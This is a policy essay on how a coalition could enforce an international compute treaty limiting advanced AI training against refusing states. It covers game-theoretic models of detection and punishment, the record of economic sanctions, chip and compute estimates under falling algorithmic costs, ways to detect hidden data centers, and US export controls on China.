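Gauthier's formula leaves out the cost of finding out whom to trust. The American economist Robert Frank included this cost in a model of how honest and dishonest people coexist. According to Living Economics' *The Evolution of Defectors and Cooperators*, the share of cheats rises with the cost of detecting them.

Suppose a deal with an honest partner is worth 4, a deal with a cheat is worth nothing, and a check that always exposes cheats reduces the payoff by 1. Someone who checks and then deals only with honest people ends up with 3. Someone who doesn't check averages more than 3 only if more than 75 percent of people are honest. Above that level, people stop checking and cheats become more common. Below it, people check and cheats find no partners. The share of honest people therefore settles at 75 percent. If checking reduces the payoff by 2, it settles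 at 50 percent. A coalition that finds no violations for ten years will be similarly tempted to cut its inspectors' budget.

Goeschl and Jarke observed something similar in an experiment where 152 people repeatedly decided whether to trust a partner. When checking on the partner cost money, participants bought much less information, and bought it mostly in the early rounds, but they trusted their partners just as much. A patient violator could exploit this by behaving well until inspections became less frequent.

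Better detection can also backfire if violators can spend resources on hiding. *Costly hide and seek pays* (2014) describes a simulation with cooperators who avoid known cheats, open cheats, and deceivers who spend resources to look like cooperators. Improving the cooperators' ability to spot open cheats did not always increase cooperation. One likely reason is that open cheats do better than deceivers because they don't spend resources on a disguise, so removing them leaves more room for deceivers. Similarly, a coalition that becomes very good at finding large data centers may be left mainly with projects designed to avoid discovery.

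The members can save money by sharing the work. If ten governments each spend 3 on watching the same outsider, they spend 30 in total, while a joint agency might do the work for 8. Güth and Kliemt (2004), in *The Evolution of Trust(worthiness) in the Net*, argue that trustworthiness survives only where others can detect it, so an organization could charge for tracking people's conduct. They compare this idea with eBay, where strangers rely on records of sellers' past behavior. But governments are often reluctant to share intelligence, because sharing it can reveal how they got it.

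Countries can also make detection cheaper by being open about what they do. Frank (1987) points out in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* that a person known to blush when lying may benefit, because others can trust him. Taiwan gets a similar benefit from admitting nuclear inspectors, although it is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. An actor that refuses to cooperate has little reason to be so open.

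### Buchanan on the cost of punishing

Finding a violator does not ensure that anyone will punish him. James Buchanan wrote in *The Limits of Liberty* (1975) that the distress most people feel when they make someone suffer is often a greater burden than paying for guards and prisons. By the time they have to punish, the damage is done and punishment cannot undo it, so they are tempted to relent.

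In his example, a member of the community loses 2 by punishing an offender and 1 by letting him go, so leniency is better once someone has broken the law. But suppose the member can commit in advance to punishing offenders. Order is worth 4 to him, and the threat prevents two thirds of the offenses that would otherwise occur. He then expects 2/3 × 4 − 1/3 × 2 = 2, which is better than losing 1 every time.

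Committing to punish is not always worthwhile. If the threat prevents only a tenth of the offenses, the punisher expects 0.1 × 4 − 0.9 × 2 = −1.4, and leniency is the better choice even before any offense occurs. With these numbers, the threat must prevent more than one offense in six for the commitment to be worthwhile. A harsher punishment may deter stubborn offenders, but it hurts the punisher more whenever it fails to deter. Buchanan notes that a community usually has to set one penalty for everyone, which will be too severe for some potential offenders and too mild for others.

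Punishment also becomes harder to sustain as violations spread. In Buchanan's example, as more Americans used marijuana in the 1960s, the public saw more people imprisoned for it and began to call for lighter penalties, which encouraged more use. A coalition could have the same trouble if several important trading partners refused to join, because members might accept the loss from sanctioning one of them but not five.

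For states, the main drawbacks of punishing outsiders are lost trade and the risk of retaliation. Barrett cites a debate about how much this matters. The lawyers Abram and Antonia Chayes argued in 1995 that treaties rarely authorize sanctions, that governments rarely use them, and that states mostly comply anyway. George Downs and two colleagues replied that compliance is high because governments avoid ambitious agreements that would be a burden for them to enforce. Their explanation is more worrying for a ban on advanced AI, which would require some countries to give up far more than most treaties do.

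Buchanan proposes choosing the penalty before anyone breaks the law and having an outside agent enforce it without the power to change it. States have no such agent, but they can make a penalty nearly automatic. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran allowed any of the main participants to start a process that would restore UN sanctions after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to stop it, so no permanent member could veto their return. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions formally returned a month later. But each government still had to carry out the sanctions itself, and Russia and China refused to recognize the move as valid.

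### Punishing those who do not punish

If members won't punish outsiders, the coalition could punish those members. The American political scientist Robert Axelrod tested this idea in a 1986 computer simulation with 20 players. A player who cheated gained 3 points, and each of the others lost 1. Anyone who saw the cheating could make the cheat lose 9 points, but lost 2 by doing so. Successful strategies spread from one generation to the next. When nobody punished them for it, players who left punishment to others avoided the 2-point loss and did better, so punishment tended to die out and cheating took over.

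Axelrod then let players punish anyone who saw cheating and ignored it. Players who punished cheating now avoided being punished themselves, and cheating almost disappeared in all five runs of his simulation. But José Manuel Galán and Luis Izquierdo rebuilt the simulation in 2005 and found that cooperation often collapsed when they ran it much longer or changed minor assumptions. Punishing those who ignore cheating also lowers the punisher's score, so players have the same reason to avoid it.

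Some people punish even without such pressure. *The Evolution of Strong Reciprocity* presents a model in which people who follow a group's rules and punish violators at their own expense can spread through a population and persist, because their groups do better. Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter reported strong experimental evidence of this behavior in 2002. They put 240 students in groups of four and gave each student 20 units of money per round. Every unit a student put into a common project paid each member 0.4 units. Each student would earn 32 units if everyone contributed everything, but lost 0.6 units on every unit he contributed.

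The students played six rounds with punishment and six without, and never met the same person twice within either set. In the punishment rounds, students saw what everyone in their group had contributed and could then pay 1 unit to take 3 from another member. In the last round, 59 percent contributed nothing when there was no punishment, while 39 percent contributed everything and 78 percent contributed at least 15 units when there was. More than four fifths of the students punished someone at least once, although they could not gain from it because they would not meet that person again.

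In a later experiment, published in 2008, Nikos Nikiforakis let players retaliate against those who had punished them, and they did so after about a quarter of punishments. People became less willing to punish, and contributions fell. The same year, Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter published results from 16 cities. In some of them, including Athens and Muscat, many players punished people who had contributed more than they had, apparently often in revenge, and punishment did much less to increase cooperation.

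The retaliation results are the most relevant to states, because a sanctioned country can nearly always retaliate. The original experiment also made punishment unusually easy, because everyone knew exactly what the others had contributed and punishers lost a third as much as their targets. A government that imposes sanctions may suffer nearly as much as its target and may be unsure what the target did.

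In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the American political scientist Elinor Ostrom reported that communities that had shared pastures, forests or irrigation water for generations usually used a gentler method, *graduated sanctions*, which start small and grow with the seriousness and number of offenses. In some Japanese villages, guards who caught someone breaking the rules of the common forest could demand money and sake from him. For repeated or serious offenses, a family could lose its access to the commons. Small penalties are cheap to impose, cause less resentment, and suit honest mistakes and moments of weakness. Under a compute treaty, they would suit late reports or small excesses, but not a project that only has to succeed once.

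Ostracism can be severe while demanding little of those who impose it. Members stop dealing with an offender they may be glad to avoid, and no single punisher stands out as a target for revenge. In a 2005 study, Matthias Cinyabuguma, Talbot Page and Louis Putterman let members of experimental groups vote to expel one another, and contributions rose to nearly 100 percent. The philosopher Francesco Guala reviewed evidence from small societies in 2012 and found that people used gossip, ridicule and ostracism much more often than the punishment seen in laboratories, where individuals pay to punish others. But a country outside an AI agreement can still affect the members, whereas an expelled player in the experiment could no longer affect the group.

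### How often economic sanctions work

Economic sanctions are the nearest equivalent among states. Gary Hufbauer and three colleagues studied 204 episodes from the First World War to 2000, and in 2007 judged 34 percent of them at least partly successful. To count as a success, an episode needed a good combined score for how far the target gave in and how much the sanctions contributed. About half of the attempts to win a modest concession, such as the release of a prisoner, succeeded, compared with about 30 percent of attempts to weaken another country's military or change another major policy.

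Robert Pape, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, thought even this was too generous. An earlier edition of the study had counted 40 successes in 115 cases, and he accepted only five of them. He argued that military force had decided the outcome in 18 of the others. Hufbauer's group replied that Pape's standard was too strict because it ignored cases where sanctions had worked together with other pressure. A coalition prepared to use force might accept the group's broader standard, but Pape's is the better guide for one that hopes to avoid force.

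Miller's point about nuclear programs applies here too, because counts of imposed sanctions miss the threats that worked. Daniel Drezner argued in 2003 that in American disputes over trade, labor rights and the environment, targets made more concessions when threatened with sanctions than after sanctions began. The 34 percent figure therefore probably understates what the threat of sanctions achieves, but it may overstate what sanctions could do against a government that has already decided to race for superintelligence.

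The countries that impose sanctions pay for them mainly through lost business. Hufbauer and colleagues estimated in 1997 that American sanctions on 26 countries had reduced American exports in 1995 by $15 billion to $19 billion. Banks and insurers can add to the losses by avoiding the target altogether. Matthieu Crozet and Julian Hinz found that most of the exports Western countries lost after sanctioning Russia in 2014 were goods that Russia had not banned in return.

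Retaliation can cost more than the sanctions. Russia cut off most of its pipeline gas to the European Union in 2022, and European governments set aside several hundred billion euros to protect households and companies from high energy prices. Prices had begun to rise before Russia invaded Ukraine, so the dispute over the invasion caused only part of that cost. The burden was uneven because Germany had relied heavily on Russian gas, while Spain had bought little.

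### Passing the cost to third countries

Sanctions often fail because someone else takes over the trade. When the United States stopped extra grain sales to the Soviet Union in 1980 over its invasion of Afghanistan, Argentina sold the Soviets much of what they needed at higher prices. American farmers were angry, and President Reagan ended the embargo in 1981.

A *secondary sanction* penalizes a company or country for dealing with the target, even if it is not otherwise involved in the dispute. It resembles Axelrod's punishment of players who ignored cheating. The United States can do this easily because foreign companies need its market and its banks. After it left the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018, it threatened to penalize firms that kept doing business with Iran. The European Union told European firms not to comply, but most large ones left Iran anyway. The French oil company Total gave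 up a major gas project there, and its Chinese partner withdrew the following year. Iran's oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day to less than half a million.

Countries that still supported the 2015 agreement lost contracts and oil supplies without having agreed to bear those losses, and Iran did not accept the American demands. In August 2025, the United States added a 25 percent tariff on Indian goods because India was buying Russian oil. India had to choose between buying more expensive oil and losing sales in America, and American importers had to pay the tariff. Secondary sanctions reduce a coalition's own spending, but they give other countries a reason to build payment systems and supply chains outside its control, which would weaken its later threats.

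A coalition that needs third countries' help for decades might do better to compensate them. Article 50 of the UN Charter lets a state consult the Security Council if carrying out the Council's measures causes it special economic problems, but it does not guarantee compensation. Twenty-one countries used it after the embargo on Iraq in 1990. A group of richer governments organized more than $10 billion in aid for Jordan, Turkey and Egypt, which lost trade and workers' earnings and were among the hardest hit. Most of the other countries got much less.

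### When exclusion is cheaper than punishment

A threat of punishment costs little if it works, whereas exclusion costs something every year. Suppose refusing to trade with an outsider costs the coalition 3 units a year and carrying out a sanction would cost 20. If both deter equally well, exclusion is cheaper only when the chance of having to carry out the sanction in a given year is above 15 percent.

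However, exclusion needs less evidence. Everyone knows which states have joined, but to punish conduct, a coalition has to find out what an outsider is doing and convince its members of it. If this costs 1 a year more than policing an export ban, exclusion becomes cheaper once the chance of having to punish is above 10 percent. The export ban also limits what the outsider can do, so it has some value even if the outsider doesn't change its mind.

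The cost of exclusion depends on what the coalition withholds. Chipmakers lose little by refusing to sell to an outsider when they have more orders than they can fill, because they can sell the same chips to another customer, but if they have spare capacity they lose the sale. A small tariff like the one in Nordhaus's climate club can raise money. When only a few suppliers have to refuse, the rest of the coalition can compensate them and doesn't need to police hundreds of sellers.

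These advantages shrink if the outsider starts making the product itself. The ban has then lost the coalition's companies a market and given them a new competitor, and it no longer slows the outsider down. The coalition would have to rely instead on threats that its members may be unwilling to carry out.

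## Could a few refusing actors defeat a compute threshold?

Suppose the United States, China and most other countries join a compute treaty, but two or three smaller states refuse, or host companies that ignore it. These outsiders could probably afford to train a model above the MIRI draft's limit. But today's leading models took far more compute than that limit allows, so exceeding it would not by itself produce anything new. The treaty would fail if an outsider went well beyond existing models before the treaty's members could stop it.

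### How many chips a training run needs

A real training run gets perhaps 40 percent of an H100's rated speed, or about 4 × 10^14 operations a second. At that speed, one chip performs about 3.1 × 10^21 operations in 90 days. A 90-day run of 10^24 FLOP, where the MIRI draft's ban begins, therefore needs about 325 chips. At the draft's price of $500,000 for 16 chips, they would cost about $10 million. A run of 10^26 FLOP in the same time needs about 32,500 chips, which would cost about $1 billion.

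These prices exclude buildings, networking, electricity, salaries and failed experiments. But about 130 chips could reach 10^24 FLOP with the faster 8-bit arithmetic that the MIRI drafters assumed in estimating how long cheating would take. A patient actor also needs fewer chips. With 10,000, it could reach 10^26 FLOP in under ten months.

Almost any government could afford to spend $10 million, and a rich one could afford $1 billion. But an outsider that spent $1 billion would mostly be catching up with models that the treaty lets everyone keep using. The first known model above 10^26 FLOP, xAI's Grok-3, came out in February 2025, and Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI's growth, projected about 30 by the start of 2027. If a superintelligence took 10^28 FLOP with today's methods, which is only a guess, training it in 90 days would take 3.25 million chips. These would cost about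 $100 billion, and no small outsider could get them.

### How quickly the number falls

Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. It comes from Anson Ho and colleagues' 2024 study of models released between 2012 and 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the study's result as a two- to sixfold fall each year. At the threefold rate, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP would take about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP after three years, or about 1,200 chips.

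Ho has since raised his estimate. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026, his best guess is a tenfold fall each year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. This estimate includes the later stages of training, in which developers teach a model to reason and follow instructions. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looked at models from 2023 to 2025, measured falls of 16 to 60 times a year, and expected about 20 for the following year. The choice of rate makes an enormous difference to what a 10^26 capability would take after three years:

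| Yearly fall | Compute after three years | H100s needed for 90 days | Price of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP | 4,100 | $130 million |
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 1,200 | $38 million |
| 10 times | 10^23 FLOP | 33 | $1 million |
| 20 times | 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | 4 | $130,000 |
| 50 times | 8 × 10^20 FLOP | 1, for 23 days | $31,000 |

At Ho's tenfold annual rate, anyone could reach a capability that now requires 10^26 FLOP within two years without exceeding the MIRI draft's ban threshold. At a threefold rate, it would take a little over four years. After three years, even the hypothetical 10^28 FLOP project would need only 3,250 chips at the tenfold rate, or 120,000 at the threefold rate.

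Ho himself distrusts the exact numbers because companies rarely publish how much compute they used, and some tune their models to do well on the tests researchers use to compare them. The estimates also describe how fast developers catch up with capabilities that someone has already reached. An outsider trying to develop a new capability could not copy a rival's methods or train on the outputs of a stronger model, so its compute needs would probably fall more slowly.

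By limiting the growth of compute, a treaty might also slow the fall in the amount needed to reach a given capability. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that much of the measured gain in efficiency came from a few innovations that help more as models get bigger. In its experiments, the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Developers were increasing their compute about fourfold a year, so these growing advantages could look like a steady supply of new discoveries. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that the improvement would have been much smaller without the growth in compute.

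If only the gains that do not depend on scale continued, compute needs would fall very slowly. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calculates that these gains totaled a factor of 2.6 between 2012 and 2023, or about 9 percent a year. At that rate, a capability that initially required 10^26 operations to train would still take 25,000 chips three years later.

A coalition should not count on a rate that low. The experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, but the conclusions extend to models 100,000 times larger. The experiments also left out better training data, which Ho thinks accounts for much of the progress. He notes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) assumes a middle rate, with efficiency improving by 50 percent a year under a treaty like MIRI's.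 At that rate, the outsider would need about 9,600 chips after three years.

### Finding chips in a state that admits no inspectors

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the enforcement of a compute treaty into three tasks: preventing violations on monitored chips, bringing newly made chips under monitoring, and finding existing chips that someone has hidden. It reviews eight proposals, which focus mostly on chips already under monitoring. Those measures don't reach a non-party, which has no monitored sites, so the coalition has to rely on controlling new chips and finding existing ones.

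New chips are easier to control than existing ones. Only a few companies are involved in producing them, which makes it possible to exclude outsiders and practical to track each chip from the factory to its buyer. Koopmanschap and Barten think tracking would still work even if a dangerous model needed far fewer chips, although a small number is easier to steal or smuggle. If tracking failed, the parties to the agreement could halt chip production.

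Existing chips are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's data on 20.2 million advanced AI chips, of which 15.7 million can be traced to the companies that own them. They expect that governments could trace many of the rest, but that about a million would remain unaccounted for. A run of 10^24 FLOP needs about 325 chips, or one in every 62,000 of the total.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is more optimistic. It estimates that the United States and China could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, so the missing 1.5 percent would be about 225,000, seven times what a 10^26 run needs. The group nevertheless calculates that a secret project with that share of the chips would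 need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, because researchers also need compute to develop better methods. The missing chips would probably also be spread among many owners, so a small refusing state would hold only some of them.

Large sites are easy to see. A data center with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a program that searched satellite images found every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

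The 32,500 chips needed for a 10^26 run would draw 30 to 50 megawatts, so satellites should find them if they are all at one undisguised site. After three years of threefold annual progress, the same capability would take 1,200 chips drawing less than 2 megawatts. Satellites could therefore miss such a project well before a small company could afford it. Koopmanschap and Barten do not think the coalition can rule out even a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

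Electricity records could reveal much smaller sites. Parshall calculates that 16 H100s and their cooling use about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American homes. They run day and night, and few businesses have such a steady load. The electric utility in British Columbia once compared the power leaving its substations with the power its customers' meters recorded, and used the difference to find illegal cannabis farms that drew about as much power as 16 H100s. The utility reduced electricity theft by more than 80 percent.

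Small clusters inside larger users of electricity are harder to spot, and Parshall thinks American inspectors might have to make tens of thousands of visits a year to find them. The country's workplace safety inspectors make about that many now. The method requires the host state's utility records and permission to enter buildings. Parties could use it to catch cheats at home, but a refusing government would not help the coalition use it.

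People may reveal a project even when its hardware goes undetected. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend using spies, whistleblowers and careless disclosures alongside technical methods. Large clusters also need regular repairs, and *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that maintenance might reveal even a site that is otherwise very hard to detect. A smaller project employs fewer people and needs fewer repairs, so these methods also become less reliable as compute needs fall.

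### What works now and what is still a proposal

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated how close 20 hardware-based methods of monitoring AI and enforcing limits on it were to use. The methods a treaty needs most are generally the least developed. Export controls, physical inspections and rough monitoring of power use work today. Registries of chips, and software that estimates a chip's location from how long it takes to answer a signal, could be ready fairly soon. Reliable meters inside chips, cryptographic proof of what a developer trained, and built-in off-switches still need research.

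For a non-party, it matters just as much whether a method needs its government's permission:

| Method | Ready now? | Needs the non-party's consent? |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Yes, for sites of about 10,000 H100s or more | No |
| Spies, whistleblowers and sales records | Yes, with gaps | No |
| Export controls on chips and chipmaking machines | Yes | No |
| Aircraft and drones | Yes | Yes, to enter its airspace |
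| Electricity records | Yes | Yes, from its utilities |
| Inspections of data centers | Yes | Yes |
| Software that checks a chip's location | Soon | Usually, because the owner has to install it |
| Off-switches inside chips | No | No, if the maker installs them before the sale |

An off-switch is the most interesting of these for dealing with outsiders. The chip would need a fresh electronic license from time to time and would stop working if the coalition withheld it, whether or not the host government agreed. But Ansari cites an estimate that such chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. The chips that refusing actors already hold have no such switch and could do a lot of training in eight years. Many governments would also hesitate to buy chips that foreigners could turn off.

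Parties can already give orders to their own companies abroad. Weijers, Veld and Baker estimated from a dataset of 775 projects that American companies operate 48 percent of data center projects outside the United States, measured by investment. The US government could order those companies not to serve a refusing actor. The host government might seize the data centers in response, but it would have to run them without the companies' engineers and spare parts.

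### Published models and scattered training

A refusing actor can start from a model that someone else has trained. Some developers publish their models' *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts, and nobody can recall the copies. Ansari cites a finding that further training on a specific task typically takes less than 1 percent of the original compute. One percent of the 4 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-R1 is 4 × 10^22 FLOP, which 13 H100s could perform in 90 days. An actor can also get better answers from some models without more training by letting them compute for longer.

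Published weights help an outsider match existing models much more than they help it surpass them. If the coalition stopped developers from releasing stronger models, the best models already published would remain the outsider's starting point. Those models would still be dangerous if someone found a way to improve them greatly with little compute.

Developers can also spread training over several sites. Each site trains its own copy of the model, and the sites combine their results from time to time. Parshall finds that this adds little to the total compute unless there are many small sites with limited memory and slow connections. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents, according to Ansari, but it is unclear whether the method can keep up with the most advanced training. Spreading out training does not reduce the number of chips an outsider has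 to acquire, so tracking the chip supply works against scattered sites as well as large ones.

### How long the coalition would have to respond

Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) imagines an agreement among NATO's members and China that some weaker states have not joined. A non-signatory that was far behind acquires enough chips to train a model at the agreement's limit and starts building a data center for them. Finke asks how much notice a signatory should have to give before leaving, if it wants to resume development in time to stay ahead.

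The answer depends on how quickly a non-signatory can build a data center. The shortest planned construction time for a gigawatt data center, roughly the size that leading developers now want, was 12 months. The shortest actual construction time for a frontier AI data center was about four months. Finke therefore recommends four months' notice, rather than the 12 in the MIRI draft. He assumes that signatories cannot reliably predict or prevent the growth of an outsider's computing capacity.

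Finke also assumes a limit high enough that reaching it requires a very large data center. Under the MIRI draft, an outsider could reach the limit with 325 chips in an existing building and might be ready in weeks, so construction would give the coalition little warning. Passing that limit would also be much less alarming than the event in Finke's scenario, because the outsider would not have caught up with the leading signatories.

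In Finke's scenario, an outsider could end the agreement without training any AI. Finke thinks that if the outsider had a realistic chance of overtaking the signatories, they might be able to leave under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention, which sometimes allows a state to leave a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances. Resuming development would protect a signatory against a rival's military advantage. But if any developer would lose control of its AI, as some people fear, resuming would make matters worse because several developers would then be racing.

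*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how the time a country needs to catch up in secret changes during a long pause. In its example, one country is six months behind another, and 81 percent of its early progress comes from what it learns from the leader. If the leader stops and the follower secretly continues, the follower has less to learn from the leader as the gap closes, so it needs 12 months to catch up. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a secret effort that began two years into it would take less than six months.

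As the time to respond shrinks, the countries have to spend more on monitoring to deter cheating. In Gan's example, the agreement stops being worthwhile after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about 32 months, while doubling it rules out cooperation from the start. These numbers depend on an assumed doubling of compute every six months and on assumed values for what each country gains. Gan describes two countries that have joined an agreement, but outsiders with growing stocks of chips would shorten the coalition's time to respond in the same way, and an export ban would slow the growth of those stocks.

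### Why the MIRI draft also limits research

Scher and colleagues would limit research as well as training because, if compute needs fall threefold a year, the coalition has to monitor clusters a third as large each year to get the same protection. Eventually it would have to monitor home computers, which they consider undesirable even if possible.

Scher and colleagues also worry about sudden advances. Ho's 2024 study estimated that the invention of the transformer alone reduced compute needs by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of normal progress. A similar discovery would cut the number of chips needed from 1,200 to about 170 without warning. Scher and colleagues add that a completely different approach to AI might need so little compute that no limit on chips would help.

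The MIRI draft would therefore ban research that makes general AI more capable or undermines monitoring. Work on specialized systems such as self-driving cars could continue. The drafters think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the banned research, so governments could monitor them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. Inspectors would also check that approved training runs used only approved methods.

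One objection to restricting research is that governments would be policing ideas. The drafters concede that such restrictions are normally a bad idea, and a government could use a list of AI researchers to watch or silence its critics. Astral Codex Ten doubts that anyone could stop technical progress entirely without measures that seem authoritarian or slowing the whole economy. The AI Futures Project's plan instead lets AI advance slowly under joint American and Chinese control, and aims to finish the most important safety work within a decade or two, before small computers become dangerous.

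The ban would stop researchers in member states from publishing discoveries that outsiders could use, though it would not bind researchers in non-party states. This could matter a lot if most of an outsider's progress comes from others' work, as Gan assumes. It would matter less if most of the gains depend on increasing compute, because the limits on chips would already slow those gains. The case for restricting research is therefore strongest if compute needs would keep falling quickly without larger training runs, but nobody knows yet whether they would.

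### Three kinds of refusing actor

An actor with no chips is the easiest to stop. It has to buy, steal or rent them, and the coalition controls nearly all the sellers and many of the data centers. Smuggling 325 chips is plausible, but 32,500 would be much harder to conceal. If the actor's compute needs fell to a few dozen chips, as they could within three years at Ho's rate, export controls would have to be almost perfect to stop it.

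A second actor might already own 5,000 H100s when the treaty takes effect. An export ban would come too late to stop it from using them, and its data center could be too small for satellites to identify. It could reach 10^26 FLOP in about 19 months with today's methods. Waiting for the chips to wear out might not help the coalition much, because more efficient methods could make up for the lost chips. If 10 percent of the chips failed each year, about 3,600 would remain after three years. If efficiency improved by only 9 percent a year, those chips could do slightly less than the original 5,000 could at the start. If it improved threefold a year, they could do as much as 98,000 H100s running today's methods.

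Waiting is therefore a reasonable policy only if progress is slow. Otherwise the coalition would do better to offer to buy the chips before the treaty takes effect. At $31,000 each, 5,000 of them would cost about $156 million, much less than years of sanctions or a military operation. The owner might hold out for a higher price, though, and other states might keep chips in the hope of a similar offer.

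The third actor can make its own chips, so export bans on finished chips do not hurt it much, and its stock can grow while everyone else's is under supervision. Huawei's data center in Horinger, in northern China, uses the company's own chips and has far more computing capacity than a 10^24 run needs. Epoch AI estimates that it has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center.

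However, most factories for advanced chips depend on foreign machines, parts and maintenance. Koopmanschap and Barten think that nobody could secretly build a factory for the most advanced AI chips today, although secret production would become more feasible if dangerous models could use simpler chips. The coalition would probably know about this actor's factories and could restrict what they import. The hard part would be persuading or forcing a government with a valuable industry to stop.

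### Measuring how long a threshold would hold

Let C be the compute needed to build a dangerous system with today's methods, D the most compute an outsider could use without the coalition stopping it, and r the factor by which compute needs fall each year. The outsider can build the system after log(C/D)/log(r) years. If C is 10^28 and D is 10^25, or about 3,250 chips running for 90 days, the threshold holds for about six years when r is 3, three years when r is 10, and about 80 years when r is 1.09. If better detection cut D to a tenth, the threshold would hold for about two more years when r is 3, but only one more when r is 10.

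It would therefore be most useful to measure r while training runs are not getting larger. Researchers could train models with the same amount of compute every year, using the latest methods and data, and record how much the models improve. They would need to work near 10^24 FLOP, where the earlier experiments offer little guidance, and do some of the runs without help from stronger models. The MIRI draft would ban much of this work, so the coalition would have to make an exception for it and keep the results secret.

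The parties could learn more about D by testing themselves. One government could set up clusters of different sizes on its own territory, and the others could try to find them without its help. This would show the smallest site they could detect and how long detection took. Chipmakers' sales records would show roughly how many chips each non-party already had. Neither the exercise nor the records would show how many months the coalition would take to agree on a response, and an outsider could keep training during that time.

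C, the amount of compute a superintelligence takes, is the hardest to measure, because the only direct way to find it is to build one. Tests of smaller models could show which abilities were improving and how quickly, but not how much compute would make a model dangerous. If the coalition guessed 10^28 and the true number was 10^27, the threshold would fail about two years earlier than the coalition expected if r is 3, and one year earlier if r is 10.

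## What if the refusing actor is a great power?

A small state that refuses to join a compute treaty depends on the coalition for chips and can do little if the coalition stops selling them. A great power can retaliate, build its own chip supply and offer other countries an alternative to the coalition. If it is the United States or China, it can also veto action by the UN Security Council. This makes exclusion more damaging to the coalition and less effective, and nuclear weapons make force far more dangerous.

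### How size changes exclusion and force

In September 2025 the United States extended its export restrictions to firms at least half owned by companies it had blacklisted. China refines about 90 percent of the world's rare earths, metals that carmakers, chipmakers and arms manufacturers need. In October it announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export many products containing even traces of these metals. Within weeks the two governments agreed to suspend both measures for a year.

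A great power can also single out one member of a coalition. That same autumn, the Dutch government issued an order taking control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. China stopped exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, and European carmakers began to run short of simple chips. The Dutch suspended the order in November.

Fear of retaliation limits the penalty a coalition will impose. In the earlier example of an actor seeking a prize worth 100, deterrence requires a 71 percent chance of detection if the penalty is 40, but a 91 percent chance if the penalty is cut to 10.

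China can attract other countries too. The Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026) reports that 29 countries, not including the United States, signed an agreement in Shanghai in July 2026 to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, headquartered in China. The organization could give governments another source of AI, though nobody set it up to evade limits on the technology. Many governments care more about access to AI than about safety rules. Brookings reports that in consultations before a 2026 UN meeting on AI governance, governments were the only group to rank building up their own capacity first, while most other groups put safety first.

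The case for force changes even more. In the earlier example, a strike with a 10 percent chance of starting a war that killed ten million people saved lives on average if the project had more than a one in 800 chance of producing a superintelligence. If the target instead had nuclear weapons and the war would kill 500 million, that threshold would rise to one in 16. This helps explain why the plan for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction starts with covert sabotage.

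The refusing power could also be the United States. The White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios said in New Delhi in February 2026 that "we totally reject global governance of AI", as Common Dreams reported. A coalition without the United States could include the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, which make most of the advanced machines, chips and memory that American AI companies need. But all four depend on American military support, so they would be very unlikely to cut those companies off.

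### American chip controls on China

American limits on chip exports to China are the best evidence of what happens when other countries try to exclude a great power from AI, but they are a rival's policy, not a treaty sanction. Belize could get its tuna ban lifted by following the tuna commission's rules, whereas the United States has not offered China chips in return for limiting AI training. The controls can therefore show how much an embargo slows a large outsider, but not whether an embargo would persuade that outsider to join an agreement.

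| Date | What the United States did |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Banned sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and of machines for making advanced chips |
| October 2023 | Extended the ban to chips that Nvidia had slowed just enough to escape the first one |
| December 2024 | Restricted the fast memory that AI chips need |
| January 2025 | Announced limits on chip exports to most of the world, which the Trump administration dropped in May |
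| April 2025 | Blocked the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for China, but relented in July |
| December 2025 | Allowed sales of the more powerful H200 |
| November 2026 | Restricted Chinese companies' use of American chips in foreign data centers |

Nvidia's H200 performs about as many operations a second as the H100 but has more memory. President Trump approved its sale to China while keeping the ban on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. The Commerce Department then cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy it, including Tencent and ByteDance. But in July 2026 a senior Commerce official, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that the quantity shipped so far was "trivial" (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*).

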